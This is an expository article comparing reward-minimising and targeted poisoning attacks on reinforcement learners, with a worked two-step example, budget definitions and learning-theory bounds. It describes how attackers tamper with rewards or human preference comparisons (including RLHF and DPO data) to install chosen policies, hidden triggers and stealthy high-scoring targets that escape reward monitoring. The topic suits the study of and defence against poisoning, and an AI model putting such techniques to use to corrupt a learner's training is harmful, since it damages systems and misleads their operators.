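# Reward-minimising and targeted poisoning of reinforcement learners: why the untargeted attack is harder without prior knowledge

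## What does it mean to poison a reinforcement learner?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it for recommender systems, robot control and conversational assistants. In many of these applications the reward comes from people, for instance as a click or a purchase, so somebody who controls part of that feedback can influence what the learner ends up doing. Tampering with the feedback during training is called a poisoning attack. The attacker may want the learner to collect as little reward as possible or to adopt one particular behaviour, and the difficulty of each depends heavily on what the attacker knows beforehand.

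### The learner and its environment

The standard mathematical model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) illustrates its attacks with a recommender system, where the state is a user, the action is the item the system recommends, and the reward depends on whether the user clicks.

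A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. The true value V(π) is the expected total reward of a learner that follows π under the environment's real rewards. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … and keeps it finite in a task without an end. The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected total after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It can differ sharply from the immediate reward. For example, showing a user an item that draws few clicks today has a high Q-value if it brings the user back for a month. An optimal policy, π*, has the highest true value.

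Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly.

In online learning, the learner produces its own data by acting with its current policy, updating the policy on the results, and acting again with the new one. In offline (or batch) learning, it works from a fixed record that some other policy generated earlier. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) regard the offline case as easier for an attacker, who has all the data before changing any of it. An online attacker has to alter data before later data exist, and each alteration may also change which states the learner visits next.

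### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also wait until training is over and then fool the finished policy, which is called an evasion attack or test-time attack. In a video game, for example, the attacker changes a few pixels of a frame so that the policy picks the wrong move. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* that the harm disappears as soon as the attack stops, because the policy itself hasn't changed. Poisoning does change the policy, so the harm continues after the tampering ends. Sun and colleagues give the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze where somebody has added a second piece. If the extra piece is removed after training, the mouse still heads for the place where it used to be.

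A poisoner in this sense can influence only the experience from which the learner updates itself, not its program. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes this data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker overwrites learned parameters directly. Data poisoning gives the attacker less power but is more realistic, since a seller on a shopping site can post fake reviews but can hardly edit the site's neural network.

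### What the attacker can alter

The learner and environment exchange information several times in each training step, and an attacker between them can corrupt any of these exchanges. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish four such exchanges in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*.

- In a reward attack the learner receives a false reward. The next state is the one that would have followed anyway.
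- In an observation attack the learner receives a false picture of the state and chooses its action accordingly, while the environment's actual state stays the same.
- In an action attack the environment receives a different action from the one the learner chose. Both the reward and the next state then follow from the substitute.
- In a state attack the attacker changes the actual state, and with it the observation, the reward and the next state.

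The recommender illustrates most of these. Sun and colleagues describe an adversary who could hide or fabricate a user's click (reward), raise a teenager's recorded age so that the system recommends unsuitable items (observed state), or slip a fake recommendation into the list (action). They also describe a more powerful attack that changes the environment's own rewards or transition probabilities, as when a seller influences customers' behaviour by changing prices.

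The overview in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that researchers still study attacks on rewards, actions and transitions. Rewards matter most for comparing the attacker's two possible goals, partly because outsiders often supply them and partly because changing them leaves the transitions alone. Any given policy therefore visits the same states with the same probabilities as before, and only its rewards change.

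### Two kinds of ignorance

Researchers commonly call an attacker "white-box" or "black-box" according to what the attacker knows. In reinforcement learning, an attacker may know the learner (its algorithm and current parameters), the environment (its rewards and transitions), both, or neither, so these two labels cannot distinguish all four cases.

As a result, "black-box" means different things in different papers. Sun and colleagues use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe only what the attacker knows about the learner, and the environment is unknown in both cases. Even their black-box attacker knows which type of algorithm the learner runs, though not its parameters. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker never knows the algorithm, and they use "black-box" when the environment is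 unknown too. *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, by Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), also uses the term for an attacker who must first estimate the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling their setting "unknown-unknown".

General taxonomies of attacks are of limited help here. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A summary by the OECD describes this knowledge as knowledge "of the learning process". That suits an image classifier, but it gives no obvious place to knowledge of the environment, which is what a reward-minimising attacker most needs. An attacker who has copied every parameter of the learner may still not know which policies earn little reward.

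An attacker with no prior knowledge of either kind can still see the state, the learner's action and the genuine reward at each step, before passing on a false reward. The learner sees only the false reward, so in this respect the attacker is better informed. But the attacker sees rewards only for the actions the learner takes. An improving learner takes bad actions less often, so an attacker looking for bad behaviour tends to have the least data on the actions it most needs to know about.

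Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker can observe. In Sun and colleagues' work, the attacker receives a whole batch of experience before deciding what to change in it, and learns from past batches. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume a more limited attacker. It knows which states and actions exist, but it sees one step at a time, must decide immediately, and lacks the memory or computing power to learn from the history. They argue that an attacker can't wait for a full batch when the learner updates after every step.

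### Budgets

Nearly every study limits the attacker's power over the rewards, because an attacker without limits would be uninteresting and easy to detect. The per-step budget, Δ (some authors write B), is the largest change the attacker may make to a single reward. Rangi and colleagues also consider requiring the altered reward to stay between 0 and 1, the same range as genuine rewards.

The total budget, C, limits the tampering over the whole of training, but definitions of it differ widely. Suppose that a film service learns from the fraction of each film that users watch. On average they watch 0.6 of one thriller and 0.3 of one documentary. An attacker subtracts 0.4 from the reward whenever the service recommends the thriller. The service makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500, spread evenly, are for the thriller, and it updates its policy after every 100 recommendations. The per-step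 change is 0.4 under every definition, but the total depends on the definition used, as the table shows. The table includes the definition from *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023), which has the same first author as the 2022 study but calculates the total differently.

| Study | What the total measures | Film example |
|---|---|---|
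| Xu and colleagues | Steps with an altered reward | 500 of 10,000 |
| Xu and Singh; Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Summed size of all reward changes | 200 |
| Sun and colleagues | Iterations in which the attacker changes anything | 100 of 100 |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | Average change per step, plus a charge λ for each step on which the learner departs from the attacker's chosen policy | 0.02 + 0.05λ, if that policy is "always the documentary" |

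The same attack therefore affects 5 per cent of training by one way of counting and all of it by another. Percentages from different papers are not comparable without a conversion, and sometimes not even then. Zhang and colleagues use "attack cost" to mean the number of rounds in which the learner's Q-values do not yet favour the attacker's policy. An attack that works slowly could have a high cost in this sense with very little tampering.

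A small total can also include large changes to individual steps. In their 2022 experiments, Xu and colleagues altered between 0.5 and 20 per cent of steps. They set the per-step limit above the difference between the highest and lowest possible total rewards for an episode, divided by the maximum episode length, because smaller changes might have had no effect under any attack.

### The poisoned environment

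In the film example, the attacker follows a fixed rule in which the change to the reward depends only on the state and the action. Let R be the real reward function and R̂ the altered one. The learner receives R̂(s, a) every time it takes action a in state s, and nothing else about the environment changes. Xu and colleagues base their analysis on the observation that the learner's experience is then the same as in an MDP with the original states, actions and transitions but with R̂ as its real reward function. They call this an adversarial MDP, though "poisoned environment" is a plainer name.

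Each policy has a value V̂(π) in the poisoned environment alongside its true value. Since the transitions are the same, the two differ only by the changes that the learner would meet on its way:

V̂(π) = V(π) + the expected sum of R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) along the path of π.

The attacker needs this extra term to change the ranking of the policies. On the film service, "always the thriller" is truly worth 0.6 per recommendation and "always the documentary" 0.3. The deduction lowers the thriller to 0.2, which puts the documentary ahead. A deduction of 0.2 would have left the thriller ahead at 0.4. Indiscriminate tampering can fail at any size, because when all episodes have the same length, subtracting an equal amount from every reward lowers all the totals equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

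A fixed rule is a restriction the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues also study adaptive attacks, in which the change depends on the learner's current Q-table. These can work much faster, but the attacker must be able to see the Q-table, and the learner no longer faces one stable environment.

### Predicting a learner without knowing its algorithm

Stability is useful to the attacker because learning algorithms are supposed to work in stable environments. Xu and colleagues turn this into an explicit efficient-learner assumption. For small numbers ε, δ and p, a learner that trains for T steps in any unchanging environment will, with probability at least 1 − p, satisfy two conditions:

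1. The best policy that it learns, π₀, is nearly optimal: V(π₀) ≥ V(π*) − ε.
2. The average distance between the actions it takes and the optimal ones is at most δ. For a discrete set of actions the distance is 0 if two actions are the same and 1 if they differ, so the learner departs from the optimal action on at most a fraction δ of its steps. For continuous actions it is the ordinary distance divided by the largest possible one.

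The poisoned environment is also unchanging, so both conditions apply to it. The first implies that the learner ends with a policy whose poisoned value V̂ is within ε of the maximum. The second implies that it spends most of training on actions that are optimal in the poisoned environment. If the attacker's rule leaves the rewards of those actions alone, the attacker rarely has to intervene. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the learner updates itself. Rakhsha and colleagues, who rely on a similar assumption, remark that the learner's efficiency will "backfire" on it.

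The assumption has been proved for some algorithms in small, finite environments. Regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes, between the value of the best policy and the values of the policies the learner used. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and according to Rakhsha and colleagues, that property is sufficient for their version of the assumption. Deep learners have no such guarantees, and for them Xu and colleagues assume efficiency and test some of its consequences. In a 2022 check on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the learners rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, their attacks failed against one variant of deep Q-learning, and they suggest that the assumption may not hold in that case.

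The 2022 wording is too strong, since no practical deep learner succeeds in every unchanging environment. A year later, Xu and Singh narrowed it to a set of environments that efficient learners can handle, but then had to assume that their poisoned environments belong to that set. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues still used the idea in 2026, defining a vulnerable environment by what an attacker can make any no-regret learner do.

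The assumption makes up for the attacker's ignorance of the learner, but not of the environment. The attacker on the film service can foresee that the learner will settle on the documentary, whatever algorithm it runs, but the loss to the service depends entirely on the true figures of 0.6 and 0.3. If users had preferred the documentary all along, the same attack would have steered the learner to the best policy.

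## How does lowering the total reward differ from installing a chosen policy?

To minimise reward, an attacker needs to know what users truly prefer, but an attacker who only wants the film service to recommend the documentary does not. The two goals can also conflict, which is easiest to see in an environment small enough to write out in full.

### A two-step example

Each episode has two steps, without discounting. The learner first goes left to state L, for a reward of 2, or right to state R, for a reward of 0. At L it chooses between "safe", with a reward of 1, and "trap", with a reward of −10. At R it chooses between a, with a reward of 10, and b, with a reward of 9.

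There are four possible paths. Left-safe has a true value of 2 + 1 = 3, left-trap 2 − 10 = −8, right-a 0 + 10 = 10, and right-b 0 + 9 = 9. A policy specifies an action for all three states, including the one its path never reaches, so there are eight deterministic policies. The action in the unreached state does not affect the true value, so naming the path is enough for most purposes.

A reward minimiser wants the learner to adopt left-trap, which leaves the learner 18 below the optimum. A targeted attacker might want right-b, perhaps because the attacker sells product b, and that policy leaves the learner only 1 below the optimum.

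### Two losses

Sun and colleagues express each goal as a loss, a number that the attacker tries to make small. For a policy π that the learner has adopted under attack, the losses are:

- reward-minimising attack: V(π)
- targeted attack: distance(π, π†)

The distance can be any measure of how much two policies differ. Because training produces a series of policies, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the losses over the remaining iterations. An attacker who cares only about the final policy can put all the weight on the last iteration.

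In the example, suppose the target policy chooses right at the start, b at R and safe at L. The distance is the fraction of steps on which the learner's action differs from the target's.

| Path the learner adopts | True value | Steps that differ from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Left-safe | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Left-trap | −8 | 2 of 2 |
| Right-a | 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Right-b | 9 | 0 of 2 |

The distances in the last column do not depend on the rewards. If the trap gave a reward of 20 instead of −10, left-trap would be the best policy, with a total reward of 22, and a reward minimiser who relied on the old figure would be helping the learner. The distances also don't reliably indicate harm, since left-safe and right-a are equally far from the target although one has a total reward of 3 and the other 10.

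The distances in the table do depend on the transitions, because they count only states on the learner's path. Some other measures don't. For instance, Sun and colleagues' "policy discrepancy" is the largest difference between two policies' action probabilities in any state, so it can be calculated from the two policies alone. Xu and colleagues use a path-dependent distance, D(π₁, π₂). With discrete actions, it is the expected number of steps in an episode on which π₁, following its own path, chooses a different action from π₂. The order of the two policies matters. For example, a policy that goes left and chooses safe at L, but would choose a at R, differs from the target once along its own path, at the start, but twice along the target's path. An attacker who doesn't know the transitions can still estimate the distance along the learner's path by watching the learner and comparing each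 action with the target's.

The true value is harder to obtain. The attacker sees genuine rewards, but Sun and colleagues point out that these come from the policy the learner used to collect the data, while the loss concerns the policy it will have after the tampered update. One remedy is importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. Sun and colleagues warn that this has high variance when there are few episodes. Suppose the learner now takes left-trap in 1 per cent of episodes and would take it in 50 per cent after the update. Each recorded left-trap episode then counts fifty times. A batch of 100 episodes contains one on average, but about 37 per cent of such batches contain none, and the estimate then leaves out the −8.

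### The attacker's own reward function

McMahan and colleagues express both goals by giving the attacker its own reward function, g(s, a, r), which can depend on the state and the learner's action and reward. The attacker maximises the expected discounted total of g. Reward minimisation sets g = −r, and the targeted goal sets g = 1 when a = π†(s) and 0 otherwise. In the example, the reward-minimising attacker gets 8 for left-trap and −9 for right-b, while the targeted attacker gets 0 and 2.

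To fit poisoning, the r in McMahan and colleagues' g = −r has to be the genuine reward. They assume that the learner's policy is fixed, and their r is the reward the learner receives after any tampering. With that r, an attacker could score well by reporting low rewards to a learner whose behaviour never changes. A harmful attack can even score badly. If the attacker adds 20 to the trap's reward, a learner on the left-trap path records a total of 12 while it truly earns −8.

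*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) defines a reward-minimising attacker. The learner is a transformer that adapts to a new task from a record of its past actions and rewards, without changing its parameters. The attacker falsifies some of the rewards in that record. It tries to minimise the learner's true total reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget, and does not favour any specific policy. The paper calls this a "non-behavior-targeted" attack.

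The function g can also describe other kinds of goals. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, calls an attack targeted whenever the adversary maximises a reward designed for a malicious purpose, such as making a vehicle crash. In an early test-time case, *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018), attackers used a sequence of perturbations to make agents trained to win a game pursue a different reward. The more successful attacks collected about as much of this reward as agents trained for it directly.

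This is a broader meaning of "targeted" than Sun and colleagues', and it covers attackers who need to know different things. If g = 1 for matching π†, then g already specifies the behaviour the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a crash has specified an outcome, but may not know which actions cause it. In that respect, this attacker is more like a reward minimiser than like an attacker with a target policy.

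### Target policies that score well

In the example, the targeted attacker's best result is right-b, which is the second-worst result for the reward minimiser. The reward minimiser does best with left-trap, which differs from the target on every step. The two goals coincide fully only when the target policy has the lowest true value.

High-scoring target policies are also a realistic choice. Xu and Singh argue that such targets make an attack harder to detect, because the learner's performance looks normal by its own measure. Their 2023 experiments used three types of target: randomly generated policies, which usually score badly; "expert" policies, which score as well as an efficient learner can manage; and "medium" policies, which score between the two. If an attack installed an expert policy, an operator who monitored only the true reward would see little or no damage, though the policy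 might still contain a specific behaviour the attacker wanted.

The targeted goal need not involve numerical rewards. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers learners trained on people's comparisons between alternatives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses the comparisons to train a model of the reward, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses them to adjust the policy directly. The attacker either adds fabricated comparisons to an existing dataset or fabricates the whole dataset, and the paper studies how many fabricated comparisons are needed to enforce π†.

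Installing a chosen policy doesn't have to be malicious. Zhang and colleagues note that their framework also describes a teacher who designs rewards so that a learner finds the optimal policy, π*, sooner. In that case π* is the target, and "policy teaching" is a common name for the whole field. A reward-minimising attack has no benign version, because harm to the learner is part of its definition.

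### Partial targets and thresholds

Many attackers would accept more than one policy. Zhang and colleagues allow for this with a partial target policy, which assigns each state a set of acceptable actions. If the set contains every action, the attacker "does not care" about that state. The remaining states are the target states, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be few in many applications. For a learner with a Q-table, the attacker succeeds when, in every target state, at least one acceptable action has a higher Q-value than all the unacceptable ones. Similarly, an attacker who plants a hidden trigger wants unusual behaviour only when a particular signal is present.

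A learner can meet a partial target without losing any reward. Suppose the attacker demands only "trap at L". A learner that would choose the trap at L but always goes right at the start meets this demand and still earns 10 from right-a. To do any damage, the attacker must also demand "left" at the start. The action at R can then be anything, so left-trap is also a partial target, with two target states.

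*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) also gives each state a set of allowed actions, but applies it only to states that the policy visits. The reward designer wants to change the rewards as little as possible, and judges the resulting policy by the original rewards. If the designer forbids both a and the trap, left-safe and right-b remain, and the original rewards favour right-b. The designer's aim is close to the opposite of a reward-minimising attacker's, though both change the rewards to achieve it.

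A threshold goal instead accepts any policy whose value V(π) is below some figure v. With v = 5 in the example, both left-safe and left-trap qualify, so the attacker only has to make the learner go left. With v = 0, only left-trap qualifies. The threshold affects how much the attacker must know about the environment, but it does not remove the need for that knowledge. The attacker cannot tell from a policy's actions alone whether its value is below 5, but can check whether it meets a partial target without knowing any rewards.

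Xu and colleagues in effect pursue a loose threshold goal. They regard the true minimum as out of reach for an attacker who knows neither the learner nor the environment, so they look for attacks that make V, the expected true value of the best policy learned, small at a small cost. They do set a standard for failure. An attack is "trivial" if

V ≥ (1 − p)(V* − ε) + p·V_min,

where V* and V_min are the highest and lowest true values of any policy. The right-hand side is the lowest expected value that their efficient-learner assumption allows without an attack. With ε = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the example gives 0.95 × 9.5 + 0.05 × (−8) = 8.625. An attack that installs right-b every time leaves V at 9. It is trivial by this standard, even though a targeted attacker would have achieved everything.

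### How researchers measure success

Papers usually measure reward-minimising attacks by the true return, the total genuine reward per episode, but they differ on which policy they evaluate. Sun and colleagues report the mean reward per episode. Xu and colleagues test the learner after each stage of training and report the highest score. This test is more demanding because an operator can save the best policy found at any point, so an attack that ruins only the later ones would do little harm. Zhang and colleagues mention another possible goal, maximising the learner's regret, which even brief early damage increases.

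Targeted attacks are usually measured by the share of steps on which the learner takes the target action. Xu and Singh use the complement, the average distance from the target actions during training, because a learning algorithm produces many policies without specifying which is final. This kind of measure also counts exploratory actions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the learner picks a random action 10 per cent of the time. With two actions per state, half of those random picks match the learner's preferred action, so a learner that had fully adopted the example's target would still take the target action on only 95 per cent of steps. Its mean reward would be 8.72 rather than 9.

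The share of steps on which the learner takes the target action also needs a baseline. In 2020 Sun and colleagues tested targeted attacks on LunarLander and on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The target in both was "always going to the right". A learner that balances the pole well already pushes right roughly half the time, so a share of 50 per cent on CartPole would not show that the attack had worked. Xu and Singh criticise such targets as naive and unrepresentative of practical attacks.

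Theoretical work often judges an attack by the poisoned environment rather than by the learner's recorded actions. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who seeks the smallest change to the rewards that makes π† the single best policy by a chosen margin. If the attacker lowers the reward for a from 10 to 8.5, right-b leads by 0.5, which satisfies a margin of 0.5 but not 1. Rangi and colleagues require any policy that departs from π† in a given state to have a lower value from that state onward in the poisoned environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require π† to be optimal at every stage and in every state that the learner can reach. These state-by-state criteria are strict because they also cover states that the target policy never visits. If the target were right-b with "trap" at L, the attacker would have to make the trap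 optimal at L, even though a learner that follows right-b never goes there.

An attack's measured success can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by state or by share of actions. Zhang and colleagues count the target states in which the learner currently prefers an acceptable action. One of their attacks, learned from scratch by a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, did not achieve all the target actions in any of four experiments. It succeeded only in target states that the learner visited often. Frequently visited states contribute most to the share of actions, so that measure would have made the attack look much more complete than it was.

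## Why must a reward-minimising attacker first find a bad policy?

A reward minimiser can aim for left-trap in the two-step example because the example lists every reward. An attacker with no prior knowledge would see two actions at the start and have no idea that a trap existed. Sun and colleagues argue that this usually makes the reward-minimising attack harder than the targeted one. They make the argument in a single sentence, without a theorem. It has four premises:

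1. The attacker must first learn which policy is worst for the learner.
2. Learning this is as difficult as the learner's own problem.
3. The attacker must then lead the learner to that policy, which amounts to a targeted attack.
4. Leading a learner to one policy is roughly as difficult as leading it to any other.

The reward minimiser therefore has a search stage and a steering stage, while the targeted attacker has only the steering stage. The comparison needs premise 4 because the two attackers steer towards different policies. If bad policies were much easier to install than the targets that attackers usually choose, the reward minimiser could save more effort on steering than the search requires. Sun and colleagues present premise 4 as an assumption. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, since an attacker who wants some damage may not need the worst policy. Premise 2 determines how much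 effort the search adds, and it is the premise that can be checked most directly using learning theory.

### The learner's problem with the signs reversed

Suppose that every reward r becomes −r. Each policy still follows the same paths, and the total along each path changes sign. Writing V_R for the true value under the real rewards R,

V₋R(π) = −V_R(π).

The policy with the lowest true value under R therefore has the highest value under −R. In the example, the values under −R are −3 for left-safe, 8 for left-trap, −10 for right-a and −9 for right-b, so left-trap is the optimal path. Any algorithm that finds good policies will find bad ones if it is run on −R instead of R.

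Theorems about learning often assume rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out −R but allows 1 − R. If every episode has exactly H steps, a policy π is worth H − V_R(π) under 1 − R, which again reverses the ranking. If episode lengths vary, the ranking may not reverse. CartPole, for example, gives a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls. Under 1 − R, every step earns 0 and all policies tie, whereas under −R the best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible.

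CartPole also shows a weakness in premise 2. Balancing the pole takes training, but dropping it takes almost none. The symmetry holds across the class of all environments, not within each one. If an environment's worst policy is easier to find than its best, negating the rewards gives an environment where the best policy is easier to find. "As difficult as the learner's problem" is therefore correct about the hardest cases but can be quite wrong about a particular task.

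### How many episodes the search can take

Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved a lower bound for the hardest cases. They consider an algorithm that chooses its own actions, stops after τ episodes and recommends a policy. In any finite environment with episodes of fixed length, the recommended policy must be within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, there is then an environment in which the expected number of episodes satisfies

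E[τ] ≥ (1/3456) · (H³SA/ε²) · log(1/δ).

The theorem requires H ≥ 4, ε ≤ H/24 and δ ≤ 1/16. It also requires S ≥ 6, A ≥ 2, and an integer d for which S = 3 + (A^d − 1)/(A − 1) and H ≥ 3d. These last conditions let the proof arrange most of the states in a tree, and an appendix relaxes them. The theorem allows the transitions to differ from one step of the episode to the next. If they must be the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

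The bound also applies to finding a policy within ε of the worst, because 1 − R satisfies the same assumptions as R. With 34 states, two actions, 24 steps and δ = 0.05, an attacker in the hardest environment needs at least 815 episodes on average to come within 1 of the minimum, and at least about 81,500 to come within 0.1. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) still uses this 2020 bound as its benchmark, and its algorithm matches the bound up to a constant factor in some regimes.

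The proof uses a family of environments in which one slightly unusual choice is hidden among many. In the attacker's mirrored version, the learner can wait at the start, up to a limit, before going down a tree of choices to one of many leaves and taking an action there. The action leads to one of two final states, normally with equal probability. One of these states eventually stops giving rewards, and a single combination of moment, leaf and action makes reaching it slightly more likely. To find that combination, the attacker needs enough data on every combination to detect a small difference in probability. Knowing every reward but not the transitions would not help the attacker, because all the environments in the family have the same rewards.

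The bound applies only when ε ≤ H/24, so it doesn't cover cruder attacks. In a 24-step environment, for example, it doesn't cover an attacker who would accept a policy whose expected total reward is 2 above the minimum. It is also a worst-case bound. In the two-step example, the attacker can learn everything from four well-chosen episodes.

Still, those four episodes have to be chosen, and the bound already applies to a searcher who can choose every action. An attacker who only watches the learner cannot beat the bound, because the learner's choices and the attacker's final guess together count as one algorithm of the kind the theorem covers. But such an attacker can do much worse than the bound.

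### Why low immediate rewards mislead the attacker

Pushing the learner towards whatever earns less at each step may not minimise its total reward. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small environment in which the less rewarding first action eventually leads to a state with a much higher reward.

The two-step example has the same structure. Going left earns 2 immediately and going right earns 0, so an attacker who compares these two figures will push the learner to the right, where it ends up with 9 or 10, the two best outcomes available. A learner that had not yet discovered state R would benefit from the attack. Random tampering also sometimes helped the learner in Sun and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this mainly to the uncertainty of the environment.

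The mistake also keeps the attacker from seeing the evidence that could correct it. A learner settled on right never visits L, so the −10 never appears in the data. The attacker sees a reward of 0 followed by 10, or occasionally 9, and the worst path it can find is right-b. If it had also seen left-safe, it would know of a path worth 3, but it would discover the −8 only from an episode that goes left and then into the trap.

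The attacker could add false rewards to get the learner to go left. But the attacker would then use part of its budget on exploration, with no evidence in the data that L was worth exploring.

### Watching a learner that improves

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot act in the environment, partly because doing so can be too expensive. They cite market making, where a trader continuously offers to buy and sell. The attacker therefore has only the data that the learner produces.

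Those data change during training. A new learner tries many actions, including bad ones. If the fraction δ in Xu and colleagues' efficient-learner assumption is 0.02, a learner that trains for 10,000 steps will very likely take suboptimal actions on at most 200 of them, and those steps have to cover every suboptimal action in every state.

Bad policies that need several bad actions in a row appear least often in the learner's episodes. Suppose the learner has settled on right and a, would choose "safe" at L, and in each state still takes the action it does not prefer 5 per cent of the time. It goes left in one episode in 20 and follows left-trap in one in 400. If the worst path needed ten such actions in a row, the learner would follow it about once in ten trillion episodes.

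Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They consider data from a logging policy, meaning a fixed policy chosen without knowledge of the environment. For episodes of H steps and ε below ½, finding a policy within ε of the best requires, in the worst case, a number of episodes of the order of

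A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ)/ε².

With four actions, 21 states and 20 steps, the first factor is 4²⁰, or about a trillion. In the bound for a searcher that chooses its own actions, the corresponding factor is H³SA, or 672,000. The hard cases are based on the "combination lock", a chain of states in which only one sequence of actions leads to the end.

This figure applies to the best logging policy, which picks all actions with equal probability. For an uneven policy, Xiao and colleagues replace each factor A with the inverse of the policy's smallest action probability in that state. In a lock with ten relevant states and two actions, the factor is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for a uniform policy and 20¹⁰, the same ten trillion as above, for the learner that takes its less preferred action 5 per cent of the time. The exponential bound remains even when the logging policy is already within 2ε of the best. So an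 attacker who watches a learner that already does nearly as badly as possible may not find out how to make it do worse.

A real learner changes its policy during training, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. An attacker who records the early, exploratory phase may have much better data than the theorem assumes, and a learner that explores systematically may provide nearly everything the attacker needs. The theorem is most relevant to an attacker who starts late in training, when the learner's behaviour has largely settled.

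Deep learning adds another difficulty, because a neural network also assigns values to actions that rarely appear in its training data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical deep Q-learners on Atari games. In each pair, one learner played and the other trained on the same data in the same order. The passive learners generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two learners gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average across 57 games. Their value estimates tended to agree on the actions that the active learner usually took, and were less correlated on the rest.

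The more the active learner explored, the more varied the data were and the better the passive learner did by comparison. Mixing in 10 to 20 per cent of the passive learner's own experience reduced the gap substantially, and an equal mixture closed it. An attacker who cannot act has no such experience to add. The passive learner also had the same objective as the active one, so the data concentrated on behaviour relevant to it. An attacker looking for the worst policy would be learning from data concentrated on good behaviour.

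### Judging a policy that nobody is running

Suppose that the attacker suspects left-trap and wants to estimate its value from a learner that mostly goes right. The attacker can again turn to importance sampling. If μ is the learner's policy and π the policy under suspicion, the weight of a recorded episode is the product of the ratios over its steps:

ρ = [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

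The average of ρ times the episode's total reward is an unbiased estimate of V(π). Every ratio must be finite, so the method fails completely if the learner never takes an action that the suspected policy uses.

For the learner that follows left-trap once in 400 episodes, each ratio on that path is 1/0.05 = 20, so the weight is 400. A recorded left-trap episode contributes 400 × (−8) = −3,200 to the average, and every other episode contributes 0. The mean is correct at −8, but the standard deviation is about 160 for a single episode, so reducing the standard error to 1 takes around 25,500 episodes. Here the attacker could learn the −8 from the first left-trap episode, because nothing in the environment is random. With random rewards and transitions, one episode would give very little information about the expected return.

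*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, the variance of this basic estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps T in an episode. Two refinements can reduce the growth to the order of T² in some cases. One weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, and the other by how much more often the suspected policy would reach the given state and action. Neither is reliable, since the paper also gives two-step environments in which the refinements increase the variance. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) instead omits states classed as negligible from the weights.

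The attacker can also avoid weights by estimating the transition probabilities from counts and planning with the estimates. This combines pieces of different episodes, so the attacker need not see the whole path in a single episode. Xiao and colleagues analysed this method for data from a uniform logging policy and found that it still needs an exponential amount of data in the worst case, because better statistics cannot make up for states that the learner hardly visits.

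The usual measure of this problem is the concentrability coefficient, defined in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Let d^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at a given step. The coefficient C* is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of

d^π*(s, a) / d^μ(s, a),

where π* is the optimal policy and μ produced the data. For a reward minimiser, the worst policy takes the place of π*. In the example, the exploring learner's data have a coefficient of about 1.1 for right-a and 400 for left-trap. One dataset can therefore be excellent for finding the best policy and poor for finding the worst. If the learner stops exploring and always goes right, the coefficient for left-trap is infinite.

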